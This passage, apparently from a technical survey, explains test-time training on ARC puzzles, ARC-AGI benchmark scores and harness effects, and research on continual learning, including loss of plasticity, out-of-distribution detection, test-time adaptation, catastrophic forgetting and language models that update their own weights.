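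On 80 puzzles spanning four levels of difficulty, a model with one billion weights solved 29 with test-time training, about six times as many as the same fine-tuned model solved without it. The model solved 16 fewer without transformed copies, and 11 fewer when the exercises were single input-output pairs with no other examples in the prompt. The second result suggests that test-time training worked better as practice for in-context learning than as a substitute for it. When all the puzzles shared one adapter, the model solved seven fewer, presumably because different puzzles required conflicting changes to the same weights.

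The sixfold gain is for a small model whose starting score was very low. The table gives scores on the full public validation set of 400 puzzles. BARC is another research team's system, and its program-writing half searches for a short computer program that reproduces the examples.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned | 18.3% |
| The same model with test-time training | 47.1% |
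| BARC's neural model with BARC's own test-time training | 39.3% |
| BARC's neural model with Akyürek and colleagues' test-time training | 53.0% |
| The last of these, combined with BARC's program-writing model | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

The combined system scored 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these puzzles may differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, and that Meta's Llama 3, the language model they used, may have been pretrained on public puzzles. Either would inflate the public score.

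The method also raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal tasks, from 50.5% to 57.8%. It helped most on tasks with a regular structure, such as matching brackets. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, where a model has to work through a calculation in order.

### Practice on similar puzzles

The 18.3% in the first row is the score before any test-time training, but Akyürek and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on artificial ARC puzzles. Some came from programs that generate new examples for each of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote another 6,426 programs that generated puzzles with new rules. The artificial puzzles included none of the test puzzles, but they had the same format and shared many of the underlying ideas.

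In two rows of the table, the same test-time procedure scored 47.1% with one team's fine-tuned model and 53.0% with the other's, which gives an idea of how much this preparation matters. *ARC Prize 2024* also describes test-time training on ARC as heavily dependent on earlier training with similar data. But more practice puzzles did not always help. The models did better after test-time training when earlier fine-tuning had left out the puzzles that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote, some of which had no rule that the researchers could find.

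The falling-block puzzle shows why the result of a few gradient steps depends on earlier training. None of its examples has two blocks in one column, and no rotated, mirrored or recoloured copy has the equivalent arrangement. Training on those copies therefore can't penalise the rule that leaves one blue cell where there should be two. If the model stacks the blocks instead, that tendency must come from earlier training on other puzzles, where the number of objects stayed the same when they moved.

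Networks can solve many of these puzzles without any training on language. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treated each puzzle as a picture and trained image networks from scratch on ARC data alone, followed by test-time training. Several of these networks combined scored 60.4%, close to the best result in the table. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, also trained from scratch on ARC data, that by the company's own account solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. The model scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor, so its skill was mostly limited to the simpler puzzles.

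CompressARC starts from random weights for each puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone and searches for the shortest description that reproduces it. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the competitions, reports that CompressARC scores roughly 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A network can therefore solve some puzzles without training on similar ones. CompressARC relies instead on an inductive bias, a preference for short descriptions that its designer built in.

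### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI-2

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, raised scores further. OpenAI's o3 reached 82.8% on the public validation set. The model's weights do not change during a test, so anything it works out about a puzzle exists only in the text it has written. There it can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. Models without this extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version of the test.

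ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the original. The best entry in that year's competition, from a team at NVIDIA, used artificial puzzles and test-time training to score 24%. The top prize required 85%. Each entry had 12 hours on four GPUs for 240 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), so the result does not indicate what a large commercial model could do. Those models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2 over the same year.

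The foundation's explanation is that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, but developers have also covered much of the space of possible puzzles in training, deliberately or not. Both tests kept their official puzzles private so that models couldn't memorise the answers, but a developer can still have a model invent similar puzzles and attempt them, then check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, the training data may include many puzzles that closely resemble a private one.

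The paper's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files store colours as digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. In its written reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but weaker evidence about how the model got its score. A model could learn the code from the original puzzles and discussions of them, which have been online since 2019, without practising on millions of artificial puzzles.

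### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced single grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to keep the games unlike one another and unlike existing video games. They compared programs that could play the games, and judged two games too similar if a program that solves both was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private. The private games are harder and cover mechanics that the public ones mostly lack, so a developer who trains a system on the public games is still training on a different distribution from the private one.

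For each completed level, the score compares the number of actions the system took, a, with the number a typical successful human tester needed, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that needs 20 actions on a level where people need 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system gets no extra credit for beating people by more than 15%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The official test ends a level once a system has used five times as many actions as people, by which point it could earn at most 4% for that level.

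At release, the best score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Squaring makes low scores look even lower, but 0.50% still means the model made almost no progress beyond the easy opening levels. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

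In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model took notes on the games in a compact notation of its own. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" as a plan for moving two mechanisms in a particular order. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

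### The 99.9% score and the model's memory

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% and claims that the model "saturates" the test. Both this score and the 62.7% come from ARC Prize's tests of the same model. The tests differed in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long. The table gives Astra's scores at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

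| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest a similar effect.

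The size of the effect makes sense if the model learns these games in context. Its weights do not change during a game, so whatever it has learned about the rules is in its notes and reasoning, and is lost if the harness deletes them. This may also be why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, the model may put more of its thinking into the visible text, which the harness keeps.

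The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies because every model works under the same conditions. On that harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do in a product that keeps its reasoning. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

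A harness can also raise a score by supplying knowledge of the games. Before the release, the ARC Prize Foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on other games. In a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. People had supplied much of the strategy in the successful case. Keeping a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no information about any game.

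### Adaptation, practice or both

The low scores at release were consistent with the foundation's view, stated in the same paper, that reasoning models do well only in domains their training has covered and where a program can check their answers. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that view. It had to find out what each private game's controls did and what counted as winning. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical successful tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games, but reported that this expectation was wrong.

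The gap between the harnesses is further evidence of adaptation. If Astra had already known the rules from training, losing its reasoning between moves should have hurt its performance less, although it would still have needed some memory to track a plan. Test-time training supports the same conclusion for a much smaller model, whose score rose from 18.3% to 47.1% when training on each puzzle's own examples was added to the same earlier fine-tuning.

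But every strong result came, or may have come, after training on similar tasks. Akyürek and colleagues' models had trained on thousands of artificial puzzles, and Cognizant's had trained only on ARC data. Twenty-five ARC-AGI-3 games had been public for over five months when Astra was tested, long enough for a developer to generate many games like them. The foundation's official ranking excludes systems built specially for the test, but the foundation, like other outsiders, cannot check what a commercial model was trained on.

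Practice and adaptation probably work together. Lake and Baroni's network learned a new language from a few phrases, but only after practising on many others. Similarly, a model may learn from related games how to explore, what a goal tends to look like and how to record what it finds, then use these skills to learn rules that were not in its training. If so, training on a broad range of tasks replaces training on each particular rule. How far this ability extends beyond small games with fixed rules is still unknown. ARC Prize notes that the games are tightly limited and always respond to the same action in the same way, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

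A high score also doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation Is Hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) tested networks on two ARC-like tasks that required combining familiar elements in new ways. Three standard designs failed on the new combinations. Two designs with suitable biases built in did much better, but a network could reach almost perfect accuracy on these combinations without learning the right features. They concluded that researchers should examine the features a network has learned as well as its answers.

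In the falling-blocks puzzle, for example, one program moves each block down until it meets the floor or another block. Another counts the blue cells in each column and paints that many at the bottom. Both solve all three examples and the new grid, so their scores on that puzzle can't distinguish them. A column with a red block above a blue one would distinguish them, because falling blocks keep their order, which a count of each colour does not record.

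## Networks that keep learning after deployment

The systems that trained on each grid puzzle discarded their new weights before starting the next one. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a network keeps its new weights and continues training for a very long time.

### Two thousand image tasks

In one experiment, researchers turned ImageNet into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a convolutional network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images, and was then tested on 200 others. It went through the training images 250 times in batches of 100, for a total of 3,000 weight updates per task. For each new pair of categories, the researchers reset the weights into the two output units to zero and left the other weights as they were. Because the pairs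 came in random order, later tasks were no harder than earlier ones.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, reports that the network's accuracy in classifying images fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network, which has no hidden layers and so starts afresh on every task, also scores about 77%. By the end of the series, therefore, the deep network's extra layers no longer improved its accuracy. The size of the training steps affected when the decline began, but accuracy fell badly over a wide range of settings.

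This is loss of plasticity, in which a network loses its ability to learn something new. It differs from forgetting, because nobody tested the network on old pairs.

In a second experiment, a larger network learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 five at a time while continuing to train on all the earlier ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, so the earlier learning helped. After 40 categories it became less accurate than the network trained from scratch, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

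The problem can also arise when nothing in the environment changes. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning on a floor with constant friction. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, which changes its training data even when the environment stays the same.

### Dead units and growing weights

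The training procedure was the same on the last task as on the first, so the cause had to be in the weights. To find it, Dohare and colleagues used a series of 800 tasks that took less compute. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits in a new way, and the network had to learn to recognize the digits again.

Three things changed as the network got worse at learning. The first was the number of dead units, which are ReLU units that output zero for every image. Gradient descent cannot change the weights into a dead unit, for the same reason it could not train the unit in Guo and colleagues' experiment that no example switched on. With one step size, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, the figure levelled off at around 60%.

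The weights also grew steadily, which tends to slow learning. Finally, the units became more alike. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ and pₖ is the share of a layer's activity that lies in direction k. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

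These three signs do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse but left all three signs about the same.

### Resetting little-used units

A new network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of that starting condition. It tracks how useful each hidden unit is with a running average:

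utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01 and 0.02 contributes 0.06, so it is the better candidate for a reset. The algorithm gives the chosen unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that it does not disturb the network's answers until it has learned something. New units are exempt from resets for a while, since their utility starts at zero. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm reset about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates.

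That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, and the method also did best on the long ImageNet series. L2 regularisation, a simpler remedy that penalises large weights, came close on ImageNet, where it kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the scrambled digits, it only slowed the decline.

Continual backpropagation protects a network's ability to learn but does less to protect old knowledge. It resets units with low utility, and with a decay of 0.99, a contribution from 500 updates ago has less than 1% of its original influence on that utility. It can therefore reset a unit that is needed only for an old task.

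The experiments also supplied correct labels for every task. A deployed network usually receives inputs without labels, and no notice that they have changed.

### Detecting an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags those beyond a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its answer, which can be very high far from the training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement called the energy:

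E = −ln(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + ... )

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the network's scores for each class before softmax turns them into probabilities. Suppose a familiar image gets scores of 10 and 5, and an unfamiliar one gets 5 and 0. The confidence is 99.3% for both, because softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −5, so a threshold of −7 separates them. In one of Liu and colleagues' real examples, a familiar picture and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

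With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a network trained on CIFAR-10 also accepted an average of 51% of unfamiliar images using confidence and 33% using energy, across six collections. Energy still depends on the network's own scores, so an input that drives those scores up can look familiar.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas will not solve this. Scores like these measure how unsure a network is about which label to choose, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A network may hesitate between two correct labels for an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a desk with a laptop on it. A cat-and-dog classifier may be sure that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane happens to have the features it uses to recognise dogs. Across 14 ImageNet models, such detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar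 images on average.

Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. They fail when training did not require the network to learn the features that distinguish new inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell dogs from cats during training, so their features overlapped, and the detector did barely better than chance.

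They also tested several popular repairs:

- An extra "none of these" class worked only for things like its training examples. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
- Training the network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
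- Larger models trained on more data did better, but even the largest had features that could not fully separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

The problem is worse for specialised networks. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trained a classifier on microscope images of colon tissue. Every training image was a tissue slide, so the features that distinguish tissue slides from other images didn't help the network choose a label, and training tended to discard them. The researchers then tested whether a detector could flag foreign images, which included house numbers, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. It missed 53% of them when it used the network's confidence and 71% when it used energy.

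As a remedy, Yang and colleagues used a second network, pretrained on a wide variety of images, to check first whether the input resembled the training data. With one detector, this reduced the share of foreign images missed from 13.2% to 0.2%. For types of colon tissue absent from training, the share missed rose slightly from 40.0% to 41.5%. The filter can keep a chest X-ray out of a colon classifier, but new kinds of colon tissue are a harder problem and more likely to occur.

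Energy scores beat confidence scores in Liu and colleagues' tests but lost to them here. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that such reversals are predictable. Which detectors work best depends on how tightly a network clusters each class in its last layer and on how different the new inputs are. The researchers could draw up a shortlist of detectors for a new network by measuring only its clusters. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available than any single detector used for every network, but an engineer would still have to identify which one it was.

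### Learning from confidence instead of labels

A network that has noticed a change, or simply assumes one, still needs something to learn from. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the entropy of the network's own predictions:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability the network gives to each. A prediction of 60% dog and 40% cat has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Their method, TENT, uses gradient descent to lower the entropy, which makes the network surer of its answers. The reasoning is that confident predictions are correct more often, even on damaged images, so changes that raise confidence across a whole batch may also correct some mistakes.

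Many networks have layers that rescale each internal signal by its mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. TENT recalculates the mean and spread from the new images and trains only the scale and shift, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights. On ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, the error rate was 49.9% with recalculation alone and 44.0% when the scale and shift were also trained to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions.

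But entropy falls just as much when a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If the picture that the network rated 60% dog and 40% cat shows a cat, TENT pushes the network further towards dog, and the changed weights then affect its predictions for every later image. When Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and adapted it to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

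These mistakes can build up over a long deployment. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested adapting networks on series of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually gave way to another, as fog might turn to rain. The table gives average accuracy at two levels of difficulty. ETA is a version of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions. The RDumb method is ETA that resets to the original weights every 1,000 updates.

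| Method | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| TENT | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% |

Adaptation helps as long as the network regularly discards what it has learned. This is useful for a camera in changing weather, but it doesn't produce lasting changes to the network.

Another common safeguard uses two copies of the network. The "student" learns to match the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a slow average of the student's. At each update, each teacher weight becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the student's. This only delays the spread of the student's errors to the teacher. The original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates, but less than 0.01% after 10,000.

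*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on damaged ImageNet photographs, where the unadapted network scored 18.0%. With a slowly changing teacher, the student averaged 27.3% over one run through the series but only 7.9% over 20 repetitions. With a teacher that never changed, it averaged 28.8% over one run and 31.3% over 20. In one test, an even slower teacher did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100 repetitions.

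The fixed teacher works because it ties the student to what the network learned before deployment. This also limits what the student can learn. It can adapt to fog, but it needs an outside signal, such as a user's correction, to learn a new category or update an answer that is no longer right.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Even when the labels are correct, a network that keeps learning can forget what it learned earlier. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that include a 1, and then only on the 17 that include a 2. It learned the second set easily, but within a few rounds it got most of the first set wrong. Children who learn addition in the same order don't forget the earlier problems like this.

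A network with two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why learning a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Task A requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 0), and training settles at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Task B requires 0 on the input (1, 1), where the network now gives 1. The error has the same slope with respect to both weights, so gradient descent lowers them equally and stops at 0.5 and −0.5. The network now gets task B right, but its output on task A has dropped to 0.5. Weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but they fit task B's data no better than 0.5 and −0.5 do.

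Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), adds the missing preference. While learning task B, the network minimises

L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on that weight. In the example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because x₂ was always 0 in task A. Moving w₁ now costs something and moving w₂ is free, so the lowest total is at 1 and −1, and the network keeps both tasks.

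Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on ten Atari games in turn. The network retained much more of its skill at earlier games than ordinary training allowed, but played less well than ten separate networks would have. One weakness of the method is that its penalty treats each weight separately, although in a deep network each weight's effect depends on the others. Each new task also adds to the weights that should not change, which leaves less room for learning.

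The method also penalizes forgetting even when the network should forget, such as after a user's preferences change. If the target for the input (1, 0) had been 0 in task B, it would have contradicted task A, and the penalty would have held the network's output somewhere between the old answer and the new one.

### Language models that update their weights

Several recent methods try to let a language model keep learning after release, but the evidence for them covers far fewer updates than the image experiments do.

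In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes statements that follow from it, and fine-tunes on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the statements that best help the updated model answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy on such questions was 32.7% before any update, 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 47.0% with SEAL. These gains came from updating the model on a single passage. When the model learned a series of fewer than ten passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined.

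The kind of training affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. At the same accuracy on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when training had changed their output probabilities on the new task more.

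Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 30% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 60%. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct styles, so they may end at 75% and 25%, keeping their 3-to-1 ratio. Fine-tuning on examples in the second style pushes that style towards 100%. Both models then always answer correctly, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far each has moved from the original, is 0.92 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of changing the model less only where someone can score the answers and the model sometimes succeeds. The comparison also looked at learning one new task, not a long series.

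*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a score. The model with an expert's worked example in its prompt serves as the teacher. The same model without the example writes its own answer and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. One model learned three skills in turn this way without losing the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting. This is among the most promising results so far, but three skills are far fewer than 2,000 tasks, and the method only works if the model can already learn from the example in its prompt.

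*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, changes the network itself so that some layers update often and others rarely. If one block of layers updates every 100 tokens and another every 10,000, a text of 10,000 tokens changes the first block 100 times and the second once, so the slow block can keep information that the fast one overwrites. The researchers' model, Hope, did better than comparable transformers at language modelling and at finding details in long texts. Those tests do not measure how much a model would keep after months of use.

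### Outside memory and scheduled retraining

Most products avoid the problem by not changing the weights. A system can save new facts, corrections and preferences as text notes, search them when a request comes in, and add what it finds to the prompt. Adding a note cannot damage the others, and an engineer can read, correct or delete it. The system still has to find the right note, and the model can use it only as well as in-context learning allows. A note that newsletters are welcome will probably work, but a few pages of notes are unlikely to teach a model to read a new kind of medical scan.

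For larger changes, developers usually train a new network from scratch on the old and new data together. The old examples prevent forgetting, and the fresh random weights restore plasticity. Starting from the existing network might save computation, but it can reduce accuracy. Dohare and colleagues cite work by Ash and Adams in which networks first trained on part of a dataset ended up less accurate than networks trained on all of it at once. Retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars in computation. Retraining also requires the developer to still have the old data, and the deployed model goes out of date in the meantime.

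Scheduled retraining also lets the developer test each version before releasing it. A test score describes only the weights that were tested, so if the weights change in use, the guarantee from the test sample no longer applies. Two customers who started with the same model may also soon have different ones. Updates can also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data could weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

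Testing the update procedure in advance helps only if the test is long enough. CoTTA, one of the methods that Press and colleagues examined, averaged 34.0% accuracy on a standard series of 750,000 images, well above the unadapted network's 18.0%. On the easy series, which is ten times as long, CoTTA averaged 14.9%, well below the unadapted network's 34.1%. A developer who had run only the shorter test would have released a model that got worse with use. It is safer to keep a frozen copy of the original model, rerun a fixed set of tests after every batch of updates, and go back to the copy if the scores fall. Those tests will catch the loss of an old ability only if they cover it, and they need fresh labelled examples to show whether the model has learned a new ability.
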